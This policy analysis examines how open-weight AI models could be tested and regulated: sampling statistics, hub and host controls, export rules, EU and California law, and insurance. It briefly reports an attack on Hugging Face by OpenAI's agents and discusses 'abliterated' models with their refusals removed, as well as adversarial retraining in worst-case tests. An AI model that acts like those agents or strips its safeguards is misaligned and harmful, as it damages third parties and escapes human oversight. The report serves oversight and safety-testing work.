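Public testers can't test every model, and how they choose determines what their results can show. CAISI seems to consider capability and popularity. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it was released. In its evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI noted that downloads of the company's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

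The best way to find a new danger early is to choose which models to test based on their capabilities. Testers can first filter models by published benchmark scores, which takes little effort, and then examine the few that stand out. But the usual benchmarks measure general skills, so this filter may miss a small biology model or a model trained for one kind of cyberattack.

Selecting the most-downloaded models for testing focuses effort on those that affect many people. The list would have to exclude sentence-comparison tools and similar models, which would otherwise dominate it. Downloads also take time to build up, so a new model would rank near the bottom in its first days, when a warning would be most useful. A better measure of reach might be how many other models are built from a given one. Alibaba's Qwen family is the base for roughly 40% of new derived models on Hugging Face, according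 to National Law Review, so a thorough worst-case test of Qwen would provide evidence about a large part of the hub.

Random selection is the only one of these methods that supports a conclusion about models nobody has tested. If a share *p* of all models would fail a check, and testers draw *n* models at random from a much larger population, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

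If 5% of models would fail, the chance that 60 randomly chosen models all pass is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so testers have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. They would need to test far more models to have the same chance of finding a rarer fault.

| Share of models that would fail | Chance that 60 draws find at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
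| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 29,956 |

A failure in the sample proves that the problem exists, but it doesn't identify the other models that have it. If a hub lists 10,000 fine-tuned language models and 500 of them would fail, testing a random sample of 60 will find about three and leave about 497 unidentified on the hub.

A sample with no failures doesn't show that the untested models are safe either. If all 60 pass, the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 5%, which still allows for nearly 500 faulty models among the 10,000. This assumes that the check catches every faulty model it tests. If it misses half of them, *p* is in effect 2.5% instead of 5%, and 60 draws have only a 78% chance of finding one.

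The list that testers sample from matters as much as the sample size. Only about a tenth of the models on Hugging Face generate text, so a random sample of 60 models from the whole hub would include about six language models. Testers would do better to list the language models first, group compressed copies with their originals, and then sample from that list.

A sensible programme would combine methods. An institute that could run a dozen thorough assessments and 300 quick checks a year might use the assessments on the strongest new open-weight models and the quick checks on randomly drawn derived models. The quick checks could test whether the derived models still refuse dangerous requests and whether they score higher than their parent models on tests of dangerous knowledge. The 300 checks would probably reveal any fault that affects at least 1% of derived models, but they would be a poor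 way to find the single most dangerous one.

### Model hubs

A hub's operator knows who uploaded a model and what documentation came with it, but not what people do with the copies they download. The operator's main powers are to require information before publishing a model, to limit who can download it, and to take it down.

Hugging Face uses these powers lightly. It encourages model cards but evidently does not require them, since a third of its models had none when Laufer and colleagues counted. An uploader can "gate" a model, requiring people to log in, share their contact details and accept the terms before they download it. In most cases the uploader decides whether to do this.

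The company does sometimes restrict access to a model. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board and then used to post there. Anyone who already had GPT-4chan could keep using it. The company still offers many "abliterated" models, which have been altered to suppress refusals, so it apparently doesn't consider missing refusals enough reason to remove a model.

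That position is defensible. Researchers use such models to study safeguards, and Hugging Face's own security team needed a model that wouldn't refuse its questions during the July break-in. But the hub could ask for more information without removing anything. It could require uploaders to name the parent model and state whether they trained it further on biology or security data, merged it with another model, or deliberately removed its refusals. The hub could then display the parent's safety assessment on the new model's page, with a warning if the changes make part of it out of date.

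These declarations would take an honest uploader a few minutes. Uploaders could lie, but the hub could catch some lies by comparing the new weights with those of a suspected parent model. The hub could also ask for a worst-case assessment of the few new base models with leading capabilities, and keep their files private until it arrives. It couldn't do this for the hundreds of derived models that people add each day.

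A strict hub would also lose some uploaders to sites such as ModelScope, and people can share files directly. A hub's rules therefore work best on people who want an audience, such as companies building a reputation and hobbyists who follow the default options. The rules have little effect on someone who passes a model to a few associates.

### Hosts and cloud companies

A host that sells access to a model can filter requests and answers, close accounts, and screen the data that customers use for fine-tuning. A cloud company that only rents out computers knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not which model is running or what people ask it.

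How much this matters depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up at least 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 25 advanced 80-gigabyte chips. Few people own that many, so most users will have to go through a company that can check who they are. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Control through hosts will therefore weaken if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models.

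Filters can also produce mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously malicious. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 will produce about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones. If the host blocks everything the filter flags, more than 99% of the blocked requests will be harmless. If staff review each flagged request instead, they will spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

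The host can reduce this burden by checking customers. It could let anyone ask ordinary questions but require customers to confirm their identity and purpose before getting help with working attacks or sensitive laboratory methods. This would let a security company investigating a break-in get help while excluding anonymous new accounts. People could still evade the check by using stolen or rented accounts.

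Filters and customer checks also work only if nearly every host uses them, because a determined attacker will go to a host that doesn't.

In 2025 the US administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. It did not adopt the order, but Lawfare reported that people were still discussing host liability in September 2026.

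Liability would give a host a strong reason to look for hidden faults that could expose its customers' data. It would do less to stop a customer from using the model to attack somebody else, unless the law made the host responsible for that too. It could also reduce choice, because a large cloud company could pay for tests and insurance, while a small host might drop every Chinese model. If liability applied only to Chinese models, it would not cover equally risky American ones.

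### Buyers

A buyer can ask for evidence that no law requires. A hospital choosing an AI assistant could ask which model the product uses, who tested it, whether they tested it with its refusals removed, and what the supplier checked after fine-tuning. The hospital could make payment depend on the answers. It could require the supplier to report incidents and repeat the checks after changing the model.

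A buyer that holds a model's weights can easily check that they are the same weights the testers examined. Anyone can compute a file's "hash", a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. If the testers publish the hash of the weights they examined, the buyer can compare it with the hash of its own copy. A customer of a closed service doesn't have the weights, so it has to trust the company that the model is the same.

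Governments buy enough to influence suppliers who also sell to everyone else. The White House's August framework doesn't cover this use of purchasing power. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that limits on the use of Chinese models are "an access and procurement fight" still under separate negotiation. Country of origin is a crude test, though. A purchasing rule requiring the same safety evidence from every supplier would reveal more about the product and would also cover an American company selling a fine-tuned Chinese model under a new name.

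Private buyers already have legal reasons to ask questions about the models they use. National Law Review warns that a business subject to US export controls could violate them by how it interacts with a Chinese model, while one that relies on a closed American model could lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Neither risk has much to do with whether the model is safe, so a company could avoid both and still install an assistant that no longer refuses harmful requests.

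Buyers can't influence people who don't buy anything. A criminal group that downloads a free model has no supplier to satisfy.

### Banning models that fail

All of the methods above leave a dangerous model legally available. MacCarthy argues that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective without a ban on models that fail them. He thinks such a ban could work because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. A banned model would still be available on the dark web, but ordinary companies wouldn't use it from there.

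The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, gives the standard reply that people around the world copy published weights within minutes. A US ban would therefore stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, he argues, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy compares this argument with the claim that gun control disarms only the law-abiding. He points out that governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, though both persist.

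These comparisons support part of his case, since a law can reduce harm without stopping everyone, and many would-be attackers are lazy or unskilled. But police can seize a gun more easily than a file, which can be copied for free. A ban on capable open-weight models would also block legitimate uses, unlike a ban on abuse material. Such a model may have thousands of honest users for every dangerous one.

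Much of the burden would fall on those users. A start-up that had built its product on the banned model would have to find a replacement, test it and probably retrain it. Just Security notes that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model from scratch, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Some of these companies profit from open models, but restrictions would also hurt smaller users.

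A narrow ban is easier to defend than a broad one. It makes most sense for a model that is too large to run without rented computers, adds a serious capability that people can't already download, and has a safer substitute for most ordinary uses. If any of these conditions is missing, the ban protects fewer people or disrupts more ordinary uses. Speed also matters because a ban within hours of release would leave far fewer copies in circulation than one that followed six months of testing.

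The law would also have to define what it bans. A ban on a specific file would stop applying as soon as someone made a trivial change to it. A ban on every model derived from that file would require hubs to trace each model's origins, which uploaders often document incompletely, and it might cover versions whose dangerous ability had been removed. A workable law might ban the original and all models derived from it by default, but let developers apply for an exception with evidence that their version lacks the ability.

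The US Constitution may limit these measures. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. When officials license speech, American courts generally expect clear standards, a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. A ban based on a published test limit, with a right of appeal, would probably be easier to defend in court than one based on an official's general impression that a model is dangerous.

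### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once the weights are public, but "only at the right chokepoints".

An open-weight model has few chokepoints, or points where someone can still refuse access. Before release, a government can require a licence to publish or transfer the weights. After release, it can restrict hosting services and advanced chips, both of which large models need. Even controlling a hosted service raises legal questions, because nothing physical leaves the country and the weights may stay on the same server. The June directive against Anthropic treated a foreigner's access to its models as an export.

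In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not apply to open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says that such exclusions exist because a model can't be contained once it is published, and that the government doesn't currently enforce the rule. ChinaTalk (2026) says the rule was rescinded in May 2025.

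The reasoning is sound for models that are already public, but it doesn't explain why a government couldn't control the decision to publish. An earlier Just Security article objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States, where an attacker could still use the model freely, and would make foreign users such as a university in Kenya wait for a licence.

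Some opponents go further. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and preserve a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely. That argument is strongest when a comparable model is already available from another country.

### Reaching foreign developers

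The American framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", a person familiar with the discussions told Axios, adding that "China doesn't care about that". A developer in Beijing with no American office or contracts has little reason to give US officials an unreleased model, and might also refuse because the testers would include an intelligence agency. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so their open models are exempt anyway.

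The US government has stronger tools, but it hasn't yet settled on any for open Chinese models. Axios reports that officials have considered restricting Chinese models in supply chains, publishing an advisory that discourages their use, and putting a developer on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which Americans may not trade in controlled goods and technology without a licence. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported. Much of this debate is about Chinese companies copying American models through distillation, and a sanction for copying would apply whether or not the developer's model was dangerous.

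MacCarthy proposes making compliance with safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic. He sees this partly as leverage, because the Chinese government would have more reason to cooperate on AI risks if its companies stood to lose American customers. In his view, the present exemption gives up that leverage without getting anything in return. He accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore facilities and customers, and that only international cooperation would fix this.

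The EU already sets conditions for market access. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and offering a free download can count as placing a model on the market. A foreign developer whose model poses systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

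These powers are in force, but in practice they are stronger against a company that has a lot to lose in Europe, such as customers and bank accounts. A laboratory that publishes free weights from abroad and earns nothing in Europe could ignore a fine, and a withdrawal order wouldn't reach copies already on European computers. The Commission would then have to rely on European companies that use the model.

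Its guidelines cover models whose developers clearly state that nobody may use them in the EU. If a European company builds such a model into a product and sells it there, the company counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. This prevents the disclaimer from creating a gap, but it makes the company responsible for a model whose training data and test records it may never see.

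### China's draft export rules

China could enforce rules on its own developers far more easily than any foreign government can. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposed export controls on 40 technologies. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 23 of these concern AI, and the draft would prohibit the export of six and require licences for the other 17. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

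A temporary duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement and will last until the final list replaces it. The next table separates the two, drawing on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and ChinaTalk's work.

| Activity | In force since 16 October 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or licensing a listed technology abroad | Register first | Licence if restricted; forbidden if prohibited |
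| Publishing the weights of a restricted model | Probably register first, though the announcement doesn't name this case | Automatic licence may be available |
| Sharing weights that are already public | Unclear | No control |
| Selling access through an app or over the internet | Not among the listed cases | Outside the controls on restricted models |
| Installing a restricted model on computers abroad | Register if this involves licensing the technology | Licence, possibly automatic on the developer's own overseas cloud |

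Under the draft, a model is restricted if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten in certain respects. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold by 20 October. Four had passed the weight threshold, including Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The size threshold works better than the compute threshold for Chinese developers' models, because many of these models use only a small part of their weights for each token. This saves computing power, so a model looks less capable if regulators count only training operations. A developer could still avoid the size threshold by keeping its next model just under 2 trillion weights.

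The top-ten condition is much vaguer. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and they can cover overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, training efficiency or safety performance, so under a literal reading a model could need an export licence because it was one of the ten safest in the world.

Two of the AI items are closer to safety testers' concerns. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and evade detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also require a licence for AI tools that find software vulnerabilities above a specified standard. A general-purpose model with strong hacking capabilities might fall under one of these items, depending on how officials apply the thresholds.

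According to Akin, the exemption for technology that is already public covers every AI item in the draft, which limits the effect of the whole list. The commerce ministry has said that automatic licences for open-source work would let exports proceed on registration, according to Global Times. ChinaTalk argues that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. This incentive works against safety, because a licence can only help before a model is published.

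The ministry could still use the system to slow releases. A licence that is automatic today could become discretionary, and the government would already know which companies to contact. For now, registration doesn't seem to stop releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, from a Chinese technology news site, relays a state media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week of the announcement, then published technology openly and licensed it abroad. The registration form includes questions about the recipient, the end use and the level of secrecy. ChinaTalk doesn't mention any question about safety tests.

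## What small developers could be asked to do, and at what cost

Hubs, hosts and public testers can examine a model without its developer's help, but only the developer can arrange a test before anyone else has a copy. Much of the cost of such a test is the same whatever the developer's size, because an assessor always has to learn how the model works, set up the tests and write a report.

If an assessment cost $500,000, it would take 0.1% of a year's revenue from a company with $500 million in annual sales and 10% from one with $5 million. The smaller company might have to give up two or three engineers to pay for it.

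Revenue can mislead, though, because a start-up may have few sales but rich investors. The next table applies another yardstick, the cost of training, to four of the invented developers from earlier examples. It assumes that computing on an advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour, the rate in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

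| Developer | Training compute | Rough cost of computing | A $500,000 assessment as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $350 million | 0.1% |
| Mid-sized company | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $10 million | 5% |
| University biology group | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.5 million | 14% |
| Company fine-tuning another's model | 10²² FLOP | $17,000 | 2,900% |

The start-up could hardly claim that an assessment would stop it from training models, but the same assessment would cost the fine-tuning company 29 times as much as its training.

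### What testing costs

Running standard tests is fairly cheap. According to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model. Running every test eight times would raise the total to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Repeats matter because agents are unreliable. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed eight times in a row.

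These benchmarks cover skills such as programming and customer service, so they don't measure how dangerous a model is. A safety assessment also needs specialists to judge the answers and engineers to retrain the model as an attacker might. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. Spending that much on testing would use up a large part of many small developers' annual revenue.

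Open-ended investigations cost more than benchmarks. METR used about $400,000 of AI services, which OpenAI provided for free, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An ordinary assessment wouldn't have to reconstruct the actions of hundreds of agents, but the figure shows how expensive an inquiry can become, even excluding staff costs.

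Staff time is probably the main expense of an audit. The lightest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe take a few weeks to a few months. Four auditors working full-time for eight weeks at $250 an hour each would cost $320,000.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act gave much lower figures for a different kind of work. It estimated that an average "high-risk" product worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or between 5% and 9% of its price in total. High-risk products include software for hiring people or deciding who gets credit. Their makers have to manage risks and keep records, which is much cheaper than finding out whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

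Some of these costs should fall. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk that FAR.AI published, estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Testing the newest models is getting more expensive because they work longer on each task. But a small developer a year behind the leaders could run last year's tests for a fraction of what they cost then, although the specialists would still charge as much.

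### Three kinds of small developer

What a small developer can usefully be asked to do depends on what it controls. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines the model with an interface, data, filters and a setting in which people use it. One model can be part of many systems with different risks.

| Developer | What it controls | Evidence it could give |
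|---|---|---|
| Trains a capable general model | Training data, built-in safeguards and the decision to publish weights | A worst-case test before release and an account of how it chose the data |
| Adapts another developer's model | Added data, tools and filters | The original's name and hash, a list of changes, and tests of refusals and reliability |
| Builds a specialised or consumer product | The product's purpose, warnings and human support | Tests under realistic conditions and records of complaints and incidents |

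A company that trains a capable general model is the only one of the three that can decide whether a new dangerous capability becomes available. It should therefore do the most, even if its sales are small. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so a $500,000 assessment would have cost it about 0.5% of that. A company that publishes its model's weights needs the full assessment described earlier, done without safeguards.

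A company that adapts a model can show what it added and whether the model still refuses dangerous requests and gives accurate answers, but it can't vouch for training data it has never seen. If it sells access through its own service, it can also describe its filters and how it responds to misuse. A few days of work might be enough for a customer-service assistant if good evidence exists for the original model.

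The maker of a consumer product knows most about the people who use it. François and colleagues mention speech-to-text tools that doctors use to record consultations. Researchers found that such tools had added racial remarks, violent language and imaginary treatments to patients' records. Comparing a sample of transcripts with the recordings would reveal this fault, which a weapons test would miss.

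Some laws already regulate products based on what they do, regardless of how much compute their models took to train. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version of SB 243 also required regular independent audits, but the legislature removed that requirement.

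Specialised scientific tools need different evidence. A university group that builds a biological design model controls its training data and release. An expert would have to judge what the model adds to a skilled user's abilities. A group that can't afford its own assessor could share one with other groups, since the same few specialists could examine many such tools.

### Matching the assessment to the model

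Large developers usually assess what a model can do first, and then assess the measures that reduce the risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. A law could use the same order for small developers and let them stop after the first stage if the model shows no dangerous capability. Developers would pay for the assessments, but most would pay only for the first stage. The results would be evidence of the model's abilities on the day of the test, and could become outdated if someone found a better way to train or use it.

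This approach fits the EU legal principle of proportionality. As *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains, an EU measure must serve its aim, be no more restrictive than any equally effective alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. Requiring a full biological assessment of every customer-service assistant would probably fail the second condition if the original developer's tests already gave the answer. The paper warns that regulators have little guidance on how much evaluation is proportionate.

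A short screening test can cut costs further. If screening costs *s*, a full assessment costs *F*, and the screen flags a share *q* of models, the average cost per model is:

*s* + *q* × *F*

Suppose 210 small developers each have a model, and ten of the models are dangerous. Screening costs $5,000 per model and flags nine of the dangerous models and 20 harmless ones. Each of the 29 flagged models then gets a $500,000 assessment. This approach costs about $16 million in total, compared with $105 million for assessing all 210 models, but it misses one dangerous model.

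Screening works better for knowledge than for complicated tasks. Hugging Face describes a method that cut a test of 14,000 general-knowledge questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. For agents, which take many steps to complete a task, the best method made tests only two to three and a half times smaller. These methods are also designed to rank models correctly, which is easier than detecting a rare but dangerous success.

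GLM-5.3, for example, built a complete attack in about 12% of its ExploitBench runs. A screen of ten randomly chosen runs would have a 27% chance of including none of these attacks, and thirty runs would reduce that chance to 2%. A screen for hacking should therefore also count partial progress and flag a model that comes close to a complete attack.

### Reusing evidence and sharing the bill

The cheapest option for small developers is to reuse an existing assessment of the model they build on. If 1,000 firms build on a model whose assessment cost $500,000, that comes to $500 per firm. The original developer would normally pay and might recover the money through its prices, but a developer that gives its weights away doesn't charge for them. Reuse covers dangerous capability only if the original assessment included a worst case, and each firm would still have to check refusals and reliability.

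Hugging Face says that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for overlapping tests because most of them publish only a final score. It recommends a shared format for detailed results, and estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than any method of shortening tests. For dangerous subjects, testers would have to limit who sees the details, because published answers could help an attacker.

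Governments, rather than developers, could pay for the tests. Lambert and Brand counted 24 organisations behind the leading open language models. If each released three important models a year and a full assessment cost $500,000, testing them all would cost $36 million a year. That would be a modest government programme, and small developers would only have to supply staff time. But a public institute running the tests can lose its funding or political support, and small developers may wait months if it tests famous models first.

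An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord split the $36 million equally, each would pay $6 million a year. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has also called for government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

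Current AI evaluations raise concerns about independence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had carried out 68% of them internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A pooled fund would make testers less dependent on any single client. But large companies would then be paying for tests of their smaller competitors, so they shouldn't choose the models or see the confidential results.

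Shared tools could help companies that adapt models. François and colleagues want more free, compatible software for filtering and testing. A grant to maintain one good filter could save thousands of firms from building their own. But free tools provide no assurance until someone installs them correctly, and a fault in a popular filter would affect every product that uses it.

### Lighter duties in EU law

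The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code accepts simpler forms of compliance from small firms, which may not have to meet some of its reporting commitments. This saves them paperwork, but they still have to pay to assess and reduce severe risks. Few small firms benefit, because most never train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

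Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, takes a different approach. Its security rules for digital products include a special category for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software that others use commercially. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report certain serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can't fine stewards. A company that sells a product containing the software has heavier duties, including checking the components it took from others. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027.

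A similar rule for AI might require a non-profit that publishes models to keep a safety policy, accept reports of faults and warn the companies building on its work. The non-profit would pay for this work, but a part-time employee could probably do it. Users would know that somebody was responsible for handling reports, though they would learn little about how dangerous the model was.

A steward can fix a fault in a program by publishing a corrected version, which most users have good reason to install. This does not work when the fault is a model's dangerous capability, because someone who wants the model's help with an attack will keep the old version. Steward duties would therefore suit models that have passed a capability screen, but would be a poor substitute for testing a model that might be able to build cyberattacks.

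### Voluntary verification in California

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. Sen. Jerry McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. By the start of 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

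The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency should let companies reuse earlier audits that meet the requirements, where practicable. It must also state that publishing its criteria does not mean the state endorses any model.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Their reports must describe any faults, suggest remedies where appropriate, and list what the auditors could not assess.

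A careful small company could use these laws to buy a report that customers have some reason to trust. The system has several weaknesses, however:

- **A compliance audit may say little about safety.** California's SB 53 doesn't require small frontier developers to test their models, so an auditor could find full compliance with it without learning whether the model is dangerous. A broader risk assessment by a verifier would be more useful.
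- **The company can hide a bad result.** AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client, but doesn't require the client to publish it. A company could keep quiet and hire someone else.
- **The legal benefit is small.** An early version of SB 813 would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.
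- **There may be too few auditors.** Industry groups opposing AB 1405 called the present supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly committee. A shortage would keep prices high, and large clients could outbid small ones.

Registering auditors could also add to the price of audits. The state agency expected an earlier version of AB 1405 to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the scheme cost that much and 50 auditors split the full cost equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year and would presumably pass this on to clients.

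The early version's legal protection would have given developers a stronger reason to volunteer. It would also have made a weak audit more harmful, because an injured person would have had to overcome the auditor's mistake in court.

### Insurance

An insurer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. It can charge careful companies less, refuse careless ones, or make cover depend on a test. But insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

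A small company with $2 million in assets that causes $200 million in damage can pay only 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company too little reason to prevent the other 99%. Compulsory insurance would make it pay for more of the risk in advance.

The insurer probably would not then pay for a serious assessment. If the firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the $200 million loss, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. An assessment that halved the chance would save the insurer $10,000 a year, so the insurer might pay for a short screening test but not a $500,000 assessment. For a large developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, halving the risk would save $5 million a year. These probabilities are invented, and an insurer would have little data for estimating the real ones.

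Trout similarly concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic risks. It has much less potential to reduce harm from small risks and product accidents, where customers already punish careless companies. He prefers a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the companies it insures, that would cover a few major developers, and he expects this to require a legal mandate. This arrangement would leave out most small developers.

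Open weights make insurance harder still, because a victim may never find out which model an attacker used. If no claim against the developer succeeds, the insurer pays nothing and has little reason to demand safer models. Insurance seems more promising for a company that sells a medical or financial assistant, because the company knows its customers and can record what goes wrong.

### The Manhattan Institute's proposed exchange

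The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading American laboratories antitrust protection in return for regular, independently assessed open-weight releases. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without being sued for restricting competition. American companies release open-weight models irregularly, which makes it hard for others to plan products around them.

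The laboratories would pay for the assessments and could probably afford them. Small firms would get a capable model with evidence they could reuse, which could also improve security. The Manhattan Institute notes that in CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model did.

A released model must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so advanced that it gives away the laboratory's valuable secrets. The Manhattan Institute admits that only a narrow range of models meets all three conditions. In a field such as cybersecurity, there could be none, if the general skills that make a model competitive also make it dangerous.

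A laboratory that loses its antitrust protection whenever a model fails will press the assessor to pass its models, but if failure has no consequences, it could keep the protection while submitting models it knows will fail. One solution would be to require the laboratory to replace a failed model with a safer or older one, and to have someone else choose the assessor.

The exchange would help small firms that adapt models by giving them a free, tested starting point, but a start-up trying to sell its own general model would face more free competition from its richest rivals. The antitrust protection would also have to be narrow, because although sharing details of an attack helps everyone, agreeing which customers to refuse could keep new competitors out. The exchange would assure only the participating laboratories' releases, so Chinese models and those of other small developers would still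 need separate tests.

### Would wider duties entrench large firms?

*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that expensive rules would divert start-ups' money from their products and leave customers with fewer choices. Appenzeller and Perault wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so gains from lighter rules, but the argument from fixed costs is still sound.

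Their strongest example is a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on answers from its own R1. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the two original models may have cost about $1 billion. If every developer who spent $1,000 adapting a model had to buy a $500,000 assessment, few outside large companies would adapt models at all. It would also be hard to decide whose costs count when several developers have contributed to one model.

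The paper concludes that only companies with high revenue should have heavy duties. But its example equally supports an arrangement in which someone assesses the expensive original models thoroughly, and the person who did the last step declares the changes and runs a short test. After distillation, that test would have to measure capability as well as refusals.

Exempting small firms leaves their customers with no evidence about what they are buying. It can also hurt the firms. Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 for an assistant from a supplier it knew to be careful and $40,000 for one from a careless supplier. If half of the small suppliers are careful and the hospital can't tell which, it might offer $70,000 to any of them. A careful supplier would then get $30,000 less than if the hospital knew it was careful, and may decide that safety work isn't worth the expense. The hospital may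 also buy from a large, well-known company instead.

With a credible report, the careful supplier could charge the full $100,000. A $10,000 report would pay for itself with the first sale, but a $500,000 report would take 17 such sales, which a ten-person firm might never make.

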